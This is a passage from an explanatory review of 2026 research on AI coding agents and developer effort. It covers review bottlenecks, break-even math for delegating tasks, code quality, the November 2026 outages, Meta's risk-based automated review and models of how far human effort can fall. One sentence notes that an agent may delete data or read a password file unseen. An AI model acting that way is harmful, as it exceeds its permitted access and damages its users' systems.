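An even earlier version, covering 500 companies, found no significant rise in features shipped. At the time, Jellyfish reported that pull requests were moving through its customers' systems faster, the opposite of the later result. The August version ruled out an output increase above 12%, and the November estimate is slightly higher. Better agents may have raised output in the added months, but the set of firms also changed, so relying on the exact figure would be unwise.

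The 56.1% figure refers to elapsed time. The wait for a reviewer to start grew by 59.9%. The time from then until approval, including any time the author spent on corrections and any nights in between, rose by 58.5%.

Chen and Stratton estimate that labor spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labor spent on review rose by 43.4%. These are the closest figures to human effort, but they come from a model of how firms divide their engineers' time rather than from direct measurement. The net effect depends on how much time each activity took before the change. If review took a little over half as much time as coding, the two changes cancel.

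In the large Microsoft survey of workdays, coding took 17% of the day and review 5%. Applied to those shares, the estimates imply that coding falls by 3.9 percentage points and review rises by 2.2, so the added review would offset more than half of the time saved on coding. This result falls between reading (a), where added review offsets all of the time saved, and reading (b), where checking stays the same. Coding and review together would fall from 22% of the day to about 20%. Since the firms also resolved more issues, a number of issues that once took 100 hours of coding and review would take about 81. The true figures could be quite different, because engineers at these firms may divide their days differently and the calculation leaves out planning.

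Adding reviewers is difficult. People who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews, compared with the 17.2% expected if firms had picked reviewers at random. By then, 79.1% of the firms had adopted AI review tools, but people still did most of the reviewing.

The number of bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Woodruff had written that most teams respond to large amounts of AI-written code by approving it without much scrutiny, but withdrew the claim after reading the paper. Woodruff still cautions that firms paying for this kind of analytics are probably more disciplined than most, and that bug reports are a poor guide to serious outages.

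### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company put no limit on spending for AI tools.

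| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines per pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Days per month with recorded activity | 14.1 | 15.2 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a reviewer's written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

The company reached its goal in the tenth month, with 2.09 times as many pull requests per active developer as before. AI may not have caused all of this increase. To isolate its effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. By this measure, output rose by about 12% at first and reached 1.46 times its old level as people used the tools more. The rest of the increase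 came in early 2026 and affected everybody at once. It could be due to better models, AI reviewers or something unrelated, so AI raised output to between 1.46 and 2.09 times its old level.

Even the lower figure is uncertain. Two stricter statistical methods put the average effect of adoption at about 14% and 18%, and neither was clearly different from zero by the usual standard. He and colleagues argue that these methods wrongly attribute gains from growing use of AI to the passage of time.

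Pull requests became larger, and more of them contained features and bug fixes, which suggests that developers were not splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the public target. They did work more, with active days rising by 8% and the share of activity outside normal hours going from 7% to 11%. If active days are a fair measure of effort, the time per pull request fell by about 48% on the raw figures, or 26% if AI raised output only 1.46 times. This is good evidence against reading (a) at this company, although the number of hours worked in an active day can vary widely.

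Part of the saving came from checking less. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer's load about doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, and most of the additional reviews were approvals without a comment. Yet the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. If quality held up, the company had been doing more human review per change than it needed, which is evidence against reading (b) as stated in the six-hour example. Reversals are a crude measure of quality, though, and would miss code that works but is hard to maintain.

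When people did review AI-written changes, the review took about 20% longer than for other changes of the same size by the same author. The number of revision rounds was the same, so the delay doesn't seem to come from extra corrections.

Adoption raised output by 44% in codebases created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones, which may help explain why the result of METR's first trial, on mature projects, was so different. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. But productive people may simply use AI more, so tripling someone's usage would not necessarily triple their output. The same doubt applies to a study of 16,223 Microsoft engineers that He and colleagues cite. It found about 40% more pull requests in the weeks when an engineer used AI most, but those may have been the weeks with the most work to do.

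### Does review slow down everywhere?

Other data on review times differ widely. Faros AI, which sells analytics for engineering teams, compared periods of low and high AI adoption at its customers, which had 22,000 developers in total. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) reports that in periods of high adoption, the median time in review was more than five times as long, and 31.3% more pull requests were merged without review. In open-source projects, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests were merged faster on average than people's, although those of four of the five agents drew more comments.

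The choice of tool and task probably explains some of this. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) examined 37,623 pull requests by agents from December 2024 to July 2025, alongside comparable ones by people. Copilot's pull requests received the most human reviews and requests for changes, while Claude Code's waited longest for a first human review, a median of 12.6 hours. Agents' code was less likely than people's to contain certain warning signs of insecurity, such as a password written into the program, so reviewers did not always have more faults to find.

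Comparisons over time can also make a general trend look like an effect of AI. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers in 103 open-source projects before and after agents arrived. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more lenient, but reviews by 228 developers in projects without agents changed in much the same way. Faros AI's comparison of low and high periods has no such comparison group, so its fivefold increase may include changes unrelated to AI.

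Awan found that descriptions of pull requests became 76.8% longer after agents arrived, and that developers did somewhat more testing. Coding effort stayed stable, but this does not establish that total effort was constant, because the study measured effort from activity in the projects' records, and the same activity may take fewer hours with an agent.

### From output to hours

If people work the same hours, an increase in output of *g* reduces hours per unit by 1 − 1/(1 + *g*). This formula can roughly convert the main results into reductions in hours per unit.

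| Measure | Change in output | Hours per unit if total hours stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, GitHub developers | +65% | −39% |
| Releases, GitHub developers | +20% | −17% |
| Pull requests, 655 firms | +35.7% | −26% |
| Resolved issues, 655 firms | +13.7% | −12% |
| Pull requests, one company, lower estimate | +46% | −32% |

Reading (a) is about finished tasks, so the rows for releases and resolved issues are the most relevant, and they imply modest savings. Reading (a) would hold exactly only if hours rose by the same percentage as output. At the 655 firms, a 40-hour week would have to grow to about 45.5 hours. At the single company, it would have to grow to more than 58 hours, far more than the 8% rise in active days suggests.

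A smaller rise in hours is plausible, and some of the added work falls on people other than the one using the agent. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* reports that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, observed that engineers can end up helping colleagues finish AI-written software. Some open-source projects have also received more low-quality AI-written contributions, which take up their core developers' time. A study that follows only the person using the agent would count the hours that person saved but not the hours others spent on this extra work.

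Staffing records give an outside check on hours. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment after firms adopted agents. Their August version rules out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff, but only a fall of more than 13.8% for engineers. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use its Claude models, reports few layoffs but less hiring. One would expect less hiring if each person gets more done, but these companies are Anthropic's customers, they use AI for more than programming, and firms slow their hiring for many reasons.

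### Several agents at once

Agents that run at the same time make hours harder to count. Johnston and colleagues found in their study of OpenAI's Codex that more than 10% of users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. Suppose a developer supervises three agents for two hours, and each finishes a task. Adding up the time from start to end of each task gives six hours, although the developer worked for two. If the developer could give only one agent proper attention at a time, some of the checking may still be left to do.

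OpenAI's figures on its own staff mostly measure the volume of text. In June 2026, the median researcher there generated more than 50 times as many tokens with Codex and ChatGPT as in November 2025, and the median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many. This does not mean that researchers did 50 times as much research. The tokens include everything an agent writes while it tries out approaches, so an agent that fails four times before succeeding produces more of them than one that succeeds immediately.

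At the company He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose to about 1.7 times their earlier level. Spending per pull request therefore grew roughly twelvefold. The company was using far more machine work for each change, which may have replaced human work, but the figures don't measure how much.

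None of these studies tests reading (c), that human effort grows in proportion to the size of the task. Testing it would require timing people on small and large jobs with the same agents. The growth in lines per pull request doesn't settle the question, because a change can have more lines without involving more decisions or accomplishing more.

### Is the extra software useful?

Producing more in the same hours saves effort only if people want the extra output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied four app marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025 in most of them, steeply in Apple's. But total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four, and a larger share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience.

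The economists could not tell whether many of the additional applications were poor or whether good ones needed longer to find users. Either way, a count of releases may overstate what developers achieved. The marketplaces also leave out software that companies write for their own use, where even a tool with six users can save each of them an hour a day.

Pull requests, the most common unit in these studies, record only part of the checking. A developer who spends an afternoon reading and correcting an agent's code before submitting it leaves the same record as one who submits it unread. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* describes Delta, a tool from the code editor company Zed that lets developers write, review and merge changes inside their conversations with agents, without opening a pull request. Some projects have turned off pull requests. Agents still opened more than 17 million pull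 requests on GitHub in June 2026, but as people move their reviewing into these conversations, pull request data will contain less of the effort researchers want to measure.

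## When does delegating a task save work, and how much checking is worth doing?

The averages for firms and developers include both tasks where an agent saves hours and tasks where it wastes them. Delegating a task saves work if planning it, writing the request, checking the result and fixing failures take less time in total than doing the task by hand.

### The break-even success rate

The invented password reset takes ten hours by hand: three of planning, four of writing and three of checking. Suppose that a developer who delegates it still plans for three hours, spends another hour writing the request, and needs four hours to check the unfamiliar code. That makes eight hours if the agent succeeds. If it fails, the developer keeps the plan but writes and checks the code by hand, which adds seven hours. For an agent that succeeds with probability *p*, the expected time is

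8 + 7(1 − *p*) hours

The developer's average time equals ten hours when the agent's chance of success, *p*, is about 0.71, so a less reliable agent adds to the developer's work. With an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, the developer spends 8.7 hours on average, a saving of 13%. Even a perfect agent would save only 20%, because the developer would still plan and check.

When a programmer delegates a task, good existing tests save much more work than a better agent does. For example, they might cut the time spent checking the agent's code from four hours to one.

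| | Hours by hand | Hours with an agent that succeeds 90% of the time | Saving | Break-even success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No existing tests | 10 | 8.7 | 13% | 0.71 |
| Tests shorten checking of the agent's code | 10 | 5.7 | 43% | 0.29 |
| Tests also shorten checking of handwritten code | 8 | 5.5 | 31% | 0.40 |

The middle row is too favorable to the agent, since a developer working by hand could run the same tests. The bottom row corrects for this by cutting the time spent checking hand-written code to one hour as well.

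A failed attempt is often worth repairing. If every repair took at most two hours, the expected time could never exceed ten hours, no matter how often the agent failed.

Clifford sorts tasks by how hard they are to implement and how hard they are to verify. Developers can freely delegate work that is hard to implement but easy to verify. They should take part in every step of work that is easy to implement but hard to verify. Clifford considers tasks that are hard in both ways the most dangerous, because they tempt people to keep asking the agent to try again, hoping to get lucky.

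Suppose the developer spends four hours on the plan and the request, then checks one attempt after another until one is right. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the developer checks 1/*p* attempts on average. At four hours of checking per attempt, the total is 4 + 4/*p* hours, which is less than ten only if the agent succeeds more than two thirds of the time. At one hour per attempt, a success rate above one sixth is enough.

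### Faults that nobody notices

These calculations assume that the developer catches every failure. Suppose instead that checking catches 80% of them. With an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, 2% of features then go out with an unnoticed fault. If such a fault later costs *L* hours, the expected total is

8 + (0.08 × 7) + 0.02*L* hours

Delegation stops saving work once *L* exceeds 72 hours, assuming that handwritten code has no unnoticed faults. If 1% of handwritten features have one, the threshold rises to 144 hours. A misplaced button will never create that much work, but a reset link that lets a stranger take over an account easily could.

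By the same reasoning, another hour of checking is worthwhile if it saves more than an hour later. The table shows how many whole hours are worth spending if each hour finds half of the remaining faults.

| Extra cost of missing a fault instead of catching it | Agent succeeds 90% of the time | Agent succeeds 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 0 | 0 |
| 100 hours | 3 | 0 |
| 1,000 hours | 6 | 3 |

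For the less reliable agent and a loss of 100 hours, the first hour of checking saves an expected 5 hours, the second 2.5, the third 1.25 and the fourth only 0.6. Even where the table shows zero, a team still has to check some of the work, because it needs to know the agent's success rate to use the table and can't learn it any other way.

### Why people switch abruptly between methods

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model an employee who chooses both whether to delegate and how carefully to check. The employee delegates with probability *d* and puts effort *s*, between 0 and 1, into checking. In slightly simplified notation, the expected cost is

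(1 − *d*)*H* + *d*[*A* + *V*(*s*) + (1 − *p*)*φ*(*s*)*H*]

Here *H* is the cost of doing the task by hand, *A* the cost of running the AI, and *V*(*s*) the cost of checking. *φ*(*s*) is the share of the AI's errors that the employee finds, so the last term is the cost of redoing the task after finding an error. Checking has diminishing returns, because people find the obvious errors first. A person's checking skill determines how fast *φ* rises with effort.

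The employee's payoff depends on the gain from success, the loss from failure and the cost above. For any level of checking, each additional bit of delegation changes this payoff by the same amount. If that amount is positive, delegating everything is best, and if it is negative, delegating nothing is best. A tiny difference in skill can therefore switch the best choice between delegating nothing and delegating everything.

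In the paper's main example, success adds 8 to the employee's payoff and failure subtracts 6. People succeed 75% of the time and the AI 65%. An employee who loses 1 by doing the task by hand should still do so if their checking skill is 0.35, but at 0.36 the best choice is to delegate everything and put about three quarters of the maximum effort into checking.

People with very low checking skill never find checking worthwhile, so they switch from manual work to unchecked delegation once doing the task by hand costs more than 1.4. Above that cost, people with more skill check what they delegate. The change from unchecked to checked delegation is more gradual than the switch from manual work, because checking effort rises from zero as skill improves.

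### When the employee's best choice harms the employer

Employers often lose more from a failure than employees do. In the same example, the employer gains 14 from success, loses 12 from failure, and bears only 30% of the cost of the employee's effort. For someone with a checking skill of 0.15 and a manual work cost of 1.5, the payoffs are as follows.

| | Employee's payoff | Employer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
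| Work by hand | 3.0 | 7.05 |
| Delegate without checking | 3.1 | 4.9 |

The employee gains 0.1 by delegating and the employer loses more than 2, even though the employee judged the AI's reliability correctly. A developer who approves unread code is in a similar position if someone else has to repair it.

A slightly more reliable AI can leave the employer worse off. If manual work lowers the same employee's payoff by 1.3, they work by hand when the AI succeeds 65% of the time but delegate when it succeeds 67% of the time. That switch cuts the employer's payoff from 7.11 to 5.42, and it recovers only once the AI succeeds about 74% of the time.

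Huang and colleagues suggest training employees to check, giving them a larger share of the benefit from success, or rewarding them for checking that the employer can observe. They have not tested the model on programmers, and its abrupt switches become gradual if each further bit of delegation burdens the employee more than the last. Their only case from real data is a clinician who worked about a third faster with AI but got the diagnosis completely right in 39.5% of cases, compared with 44.7% when working alone.

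### How often do developers check?

Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, surveyed more than 1,100 professional developers for a 2026 report. It found that 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code, but only 48% said they always verified it before committing it to the project's history. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 116 developers in Bangladesh, of whom 25% said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it and 99.1% had at some point accepted code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. Those who read the code carefully reported fewer such bugs, though they may also differ from the other developers in other ways.

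An agent can also do damage that no code review would reveal, for instance by deleting data or reading a file of passwords. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 agent users. Even among those who carefully read most or all of the code, 61% frequently let some kind of agent action through without looking closely. Of all respondents, 69% said that line-by-line review could not keep up.

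The share of work that gets checked can fall even if reviewers are as careful as before. *Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) gives a formula for the share checked. If machines can check a share *m* of the work, and people have time to check a fraction *v* of the rest, the total is *m* + (1 − *m*)*v*. With *m* = 0.2 and *v* = 0.5, it is 60%. If the volume of work doubles and nobody hires more reviewers, *v* halves and the share checked falls to 40%. If machines could do all the checking, the share would stay at 100%.

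### Does the code get worse?

The most careful evidence of harm comes from *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026), which compared open-source projects that adopted agents, mostly in spring and summer 2025, with similar projects that didn't. After adoption, warnings from an automatic code checker rose by about 18%, and a measure of how hard the code is to follow rose by about 39%. Projects that hadn't used AI tools before also produced 36% more commits (recorded sets of changes). Projects that already used AI code editors gained almost no speed, but the complexity of their code increased just as much.

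Some of the differences appeared before the projects adopted agents, so adoption may not explain all of the increase. The study also didn't measure how carefully people checked the code. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) reports a smaller loss of quality among projects that store written instructions for their agents alongside the code, which suggests that how a team uses agents affects quality.

Other studies found no general decline. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) compared open-source projects before and after they adopted AI. The share of commits that fixed bugs did not rise significantly, and automatic builds and tests failed about as often as before. Kraishan found that on several measures of quality and later maintenance, agents differed more from each other than from people. In *Echoes of AI* (2025), a randomized trial, developers extended code that others had written with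 or without AI assistants. The trial found no reliable difference in how efficiently they did so, though it used an earlier generation of assistants.

These results are compatible, because warnings and complexity are only signs of possible trouble. A team's code may have both for years without more bugs reaching users. Bug reports at the 655 firms described earlier did not rise significantly either. But any harm from complexity would probably appear slowly, and most of these studies cover only months.

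### The outages of November 2026

On November 13, 2026, the US aviation authority grounded every departure in the country for more than four hours. Microsoft's Outlook was down for most of that day, and several banks and other organizations had major outages within the week. The reported causes were more ordinary than the cyberattack or rogue AI that many people suspected.

- Officials finally blamed newly installed fiber-optic cable for the grounded flights, according to Hanna and Muldowney, in *Why is Everything Breaking?*
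- Microsoft traced its outage to a faulty fix that it had released in July. The bug froze servers only under a certain kind of load, so it stayed in use for more than three months before causing the outage. Microsoft said AI agents had nothing to do with it, as Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, reports.
- Banks and the National Security Agency reportedly blamed rushed fixes for security flaws that AI had found (Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*).

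None of these reported causes is unread AI-written code, but the rushed fixes still illustrate the problems that checking too little can cause. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) describes technical staff scrambling to repair the flaws that AI uncovers, with some of the repairs causing new failures. Finding flaws had become much faster, but the fixes still needed testing.

*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) cites a report in which four in five organizations said AI code had caused them an outage. That figure doesn't show whether AI code fails more often than human code, because an organization counts the same whether it had one such outage or many.

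### Understanding one's own code

People who delegate code may find it harder to check or repair later. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 students, academics and developers write one small program by hand and another with a chatbot. The researchers then planted bugs in both programs, and in a third that the participants had never seen, and asked the participants to find the bugs.

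| Average | Written by hand | Written with the chatbot | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to write | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | – |
| Time spent looking for bugs | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Planted bugs found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |

The chatbot saved about ten minutes of writing and added only half a minute to the search for bugs, but people missed more of them. The loss could be much greater in larger programs or months later. Participants did not obviously spend the saved time on extra checking. Ten admitted that they had checked the generated code only superficially, and one called it "a problem for my future self."

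In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a simple web game. One group used an agent that edited their code, while the other used a chatbot that offered only short, general examples. The agent group built better games but did much worse on questions about their own code. When everyone then had to extend their game without an agent, the two groups did about equally well, apparently because the agent group's better starting code made up for their weaker understanding.

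Within the agent group, students who approved edits one file at a time answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for those who accepted edits automatically. These subgroups had only seven and six people, and the students who approved each file already knew more about web programming.

In the password-reset calculation, redoing a failed feature takes seven hours only if the developer still understands the surrounding code. If it took 14 hours, the break-even success rate would rise from 0.71 to 0.86. Clifford uses the term "verification debt" for the way unchecked features make later ones harder to verify and build.

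Gan raises the possibility that a whole profession could slowly lose its ability to judge work. If people learn to judge work by doing it, giving beginners' work to AI will leave fewer senior people who can judge it well years later. Too little time has passed to test this.

### Where light checking is reasonable

Developers already vary how carefully they check code. In interviews for *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), several said they reviewed code going to users more strictly than internal or experimental code. Participants in the study by Oertel and colleagues were more willing to understand code less well if it was simple, unimportant or easy to verify.

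How much checking is worth doing depends largely on how much harm a missed fault would do. If a prototype crashes, its author can restart it. A script that sorts one person's holiday photos can skip a few without much harm, provided it works on copies. In both cases, an extra hour of checking would probably be more trouble than the fault. That changes when a team starts selling the prototype, so someone has to check it properly then.

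Light checking is also safer when the team can undo a change. If a new page layout confuses customers, the team can restore the old one in minutes. But restoring the old code won't recover an account that somebody has already stolen through a faulty reset link. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy, more than half of the answers were about making agents' actions limited, visible or reversible.

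### Checking by risk

Teams can also focus their checking where faults are most likely or most harmful. Half of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed require extra human review for high-risk changes.

Meta does this on a large scale, as Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe. Over one year, the typical change there doubled in length and each developer submitted 51% more changes, so there was about three times as much code per developer to review. Meta's system, called RADAR, lets some changes skip human review. For most AI-generated changes, it works as follows:

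1. Fixed rules send certain changes to a person, including any to code that Meta has published as open source.
2. A statistical model estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident.
3. A language model reads the code and rejects the change if it finds signs of risk or is not confident enough that the change is safe.
4. Approved changes wait for a set time, during which a person can still reject them.

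The permitted level of risk depends on the source of the change. By default, a human-written change qualifies only if its risk score is among the lowest 5%. The limit is 20% for most AI tools and 50% for AI tasks with a good record, including no incidents in the past 60 days. Many of those tasks are routine, such as removing unused code.

RADAR reviewed more than 535,000 changes and released about 331,000 of them. The changes it reviewed were later reversed a third as often as other changes and caused incidents at one fiftieth of the rate. This shows that a large company can identify many changes that rarely cause trouble, but because Meta chose low-risk changes for the system, we can't conclude that automatic review is better than human review.

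Adams and colleagues give an example in which the risk model flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. A flagged change would be 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one. If a team has 1,000 changes that take half an hour each to review, reviewing them all takes 500 hours, while reviewing only the flagged ones takes 50. But the model would miss 40% of the incident-causing changes, so the team would need tests or AI reviewers to catch them.

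The team should also read a random sample of the unflagged changes, in case the risk scores are wrong. If 2% of the unflagged changes were faulty, a sample of 150 would include at least one faulty change about 95% of the time. Reading the sample would take 75 hours, and the readers would find only the faults they could recognize.

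## How far can human effort fall as agents improve?

The earlier calculation kept the time for planning, writing the request and checking fixed, so a developer who delegates the password reset to an agent that never fails still works eight hours. Better agents may reduce that time too. Researchers have built several models of how far it can fall, and in most of them the savings have a limit, which depends on how much human work the researchers assume remains for each piece of software.

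### A model in which effort grows with the task

Liang makes the most explicit case for reading (c), that human effort grows in proportion to the task. The model, from March 2026, treats a task as a series of *E* small decisions and divides the human work into four parts:

- specification, which means telling the agent what it can't guess
- checking the output
- correcting errors
- decomposition, which means splitting the task into pieces that an agent can handle

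Liang calls a decision "novel" if the agent can't settle it from the shared prior. If a fraction *ν* of the decisions are novel, specification takes *νE* units of effort, where one unit is the effort of specifying one decision. Liang assumes that the other three parts also take a fixed amount of effort per decision, so the total is

*H* = (*ν* + *c*ᵥ + *c*ₑ + *c*ₛ) × *E*

where *c*ᵥ is the rate for checking, *c*ₑ for correcting errors and *c*ₛ for splitting the task. A better agent can lower any of these rates. But as long as one of them stays above zero, a task with twice as many decisions takes twice the effort. Liang concludes that better agents lower the rate without changing the proportionality.

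Liang simulated this with a weaker and a stronger agent on tasks of up to 5,000 decisions. The stronger agent makes fewer mistakes, catches 80% of those it makes, and produces work that is easier to check. Human effort per decision fell from 0.84 units with the weaker agent to 0.36 with the stronger one. The simulation leaves out decomposition, and its settings imply the following breakdown.

| Effort per decision | Weaker agent | Stronger agent |
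|---|---|---|
| Specifying | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Checking | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Correcting | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| Total | 0.84 | 0.36 |

The combined effort of checking and correcting fell by 89%. The effort of specifying didn't fall, but only because Liang gave both agents the same share of novel decisions. In a separate simulation, Liang varied how much the agent could infer about what the person wanted. Effort per decision was 1.05 units when the agent could infer nothing and 0.06 when it could infer 99%.

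### Proportional effort can still be very small

Liang acknowledges assuming the proportionality and calls the step that derives it "essentially bookkeeping", so the simulations confirm the arithmetic but don't test how people work. Liang also cites benchmark results in which agents solved 65–75% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified but only 19–21% in SWE-EVO, where the changes are less familiar and involve many files. These results are evidence that agents have more trouble with novel work, but they don't show whether a person needs twice the hours for a task twice the size.

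Even if human effort is exactly proportional to the number of decisions in a task, very little human work could remain. At 0.36 units per decision, a task with 1,000 decisions takes 360 units. If the rate fell a hundredfold, the same task would take 3.6 units. A developer who then took on tasks a hundred times as large would be back at 360 units, and might well feel that programming takes as much effort as ever.

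Liang also argues that people will have to keep checking often. If an agent gets each decision right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it gets *k* decisions in a row right with probability *pᵏ*. At 99% per decision, it completes 100 decisions without an error only 37% of the time. The table shows how often a person must check to have at least an 80% chance that the work since the last check has no errors.

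| Decisions the agent gets right | Decisions between checks | Checks per 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 500 |
| 99% | 22 | 45 |
| 99.9% | 223 | 4 or 5 |
| 99.99% | 2,231 | Fewer than 1 |

By this formula, each added nine of reliability makes checks about ten times rarer, although Liang writes that they become rarer only logarithmically as agents improve. Liang also cites AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's observation that each nine takes about as much engineering work as the one before. If so, steady engineering work would reduce the number of checks exponentially. The saving in hours may be smaller, since a check that covers 223 decisions probably takes longer than one that covers two.

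Liang also holds that people need experience in proportion to the size of the task to learn how far they can trust an agent, but sampling suggests that they don't. A sample of 150 changes would probably reveal a 2% fault rate whether the team has 10,000 changes or a million. The team needs a larger sample only if it wants a lower fault rate, as it might if it can't tolerate more faults in total when the number of changes grows.

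### What if the assumptions fail?

Liang lists five assumptions and explains what would happen if each were wrong.

| Assumption | How it could fail | Effect on human effort |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions are independent | One decision settles many others | Specification grows more slowly than the task |
| Each decision is either novel or routine | The agent guesses some novel ones correctly | A lower rate, still proportional |
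| Checking means inspecting the output | Tests or proofs do the checking | Checking may take the same effort at any size |
| People know what they want beforehand | They find out by looking at drafts | More effort |
| The agent doesn't learn during the task | It learns from each answer | Specification grows very slowly |

Liang thinks the last one is the most likely to fail eventually. If learning reduced an agent's chance of needing help from 1 on the first decision to 1/2 on the second, 1/3 on the third and so on, it would need help about 7.5 times in 1,000 decisions and only about 9.8 times in 10,000. Agents can already refer back to answers from earlier in a session, but Liang points out that this doesn't change the model's weights.

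People can also save instructions and reuse them. Johnston and colleagues found that 26.6% of Codex users use "skills", which are shareable instructions for complex workflows. If a team writes down that every emailed link must expire after use, it doesn't have to specify this again for later features. Liang is right that reuse across tasks only moves the boundary between novel and routine decisions, but moving it lowers *ν* and therefore the human effort.

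Some goals are also very short. Liang gives the example of telling an agent to take $10,000 and build an app that earns $100,000 a year, which is quick to specify and check. Liang expects the person would turn out to have other wishes, such as that the app be clearly legal and not collapse after six months. More complex work would bring more of these wishes. But one wish, such as "do nothing legally doubtful", can apply to thousands of decisions, so the number of wishes could grow much more slowly than the number of decisions.

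Liang's basic model covers one person. In a version for teams, people also have to coordinate, and better agents make this harder because everyone produces more work for the others to integrate. For a 5,000-decision project, the fastest team shrinks from 100 people without AI to 18 with very capable agents. The project takes about half as long, so total human effort falls by 90%. This again follows from Liang's assumption that the effort per decision is 1 without AI and 0.1 with the best agents.

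### When the next step still needs people

The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang address this question by looking at output instead of effort. Their field estimates showed large gains in code but small gains in releases. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, they explain the gap with a model in which each step, such as turning code into a finished pull request, combines the previous step's output with human effort.

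Suppose agents multiply the supply of code by *A*, while human effort at the next step stays fixed. The output of that step then grows by a factor of

[*θAᵖ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*p*), with *p* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

Here *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between code and human effort. The share *θ* measures how much the step depends on code: at the starting point, 1% more code raises its output by *θ*%. (In this formula, *p* is not a probability.) The economists estimate *σ* at 0.25, which makes *p* equal to −3. As *A* grows, *A*⁻³ shrinks towards zero and the first term disappears. For any *σ* below 1, the gain therefore has an upper limit of

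(1 − *θ*)^(*σ*/(*σ* − 1))

At *σ* = 0.25, most of the possible gain comes early.

| Share *θ* | Twice as much code | Ten times as much | Unlimited code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.21 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 0.75 | 1.43 | 1.59 | 1.59 |
| 0.9 | 1.68 | 2.15 | 2.15 |

According to a commentary also titled *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, the economists estimate *θ* at about 0.75. Unlimited code would then raise the output of the next step by at most 59%. If the two steps after that had the same values and no help from AI, the gain would shrink to 32% and then 20%.

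The limit is very sensitive to *σ*. With *θ* at 0.5, the limit is 1.26 when *σ* is 0.25, 2 when it is 0.5, and 16 when it is 0.8. If *σ* is 1 or above, there is no limit. The estimate of 0.25 comes from developers' behavior between 2022 and 2026. A team that learns to replace some of its reading with agent-written tests might have a higher *σ*.

The economists also hold human effort at the later steps fixed to keep the mathematics manageable. In practice, developers who no longer write code can review it. Once code is unlimited, doubling the hours at the next step doubles that step's output. If a team that had split its time equally between the two steps moved all of it to the second, the limit for *θ* = 0.5 would rise from 1.26 to 2.52.

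If nobody needs to review the agents' output, the limit disappears. In the model, each hour of review can cover *φ* units of AI output, so if an agent's work becomes twice as easy to review, the same person can approve twice as much. As *φ* grows without bound, people no longer limit the step's output, which can grow as fast as the agents can work. The model doesn't predict how large *φ* will become. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that the researchers expect better AI to ease the human bottlenecks, though Demirer makes an exception for processes that depend on technical or institutional knowledge.

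### The cost of doing and the cost of checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, ask whether checking can keep up with automation. They describe a race between two costs:

- cost to automate = complexity of the task / (computing power × available knowledge)
- cost to verify = expert's wage × time until errors show / expert's experience

Doubling computing power halves the cost to automate, but computing power is not a factor in the cost to verify, which depends on how soon a mistake becomes visible. A compiler reports some errors within milliseconds, while a password reset link that works twice may go unnoticed for months. Experienced people can foresee more problems without waiting for them to appear, but they earn more, so checking could become more expensive even as it gets faster.

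An agent takes over a task once the agent costs less than a person. The budget for checking its work depends on the value of the task.

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Agents do the work and people verify it | Agents can do the work, but nobody can afford to verify it |
| **Expensive to automate** | People do the work | Neither automation nor verification is affordable |

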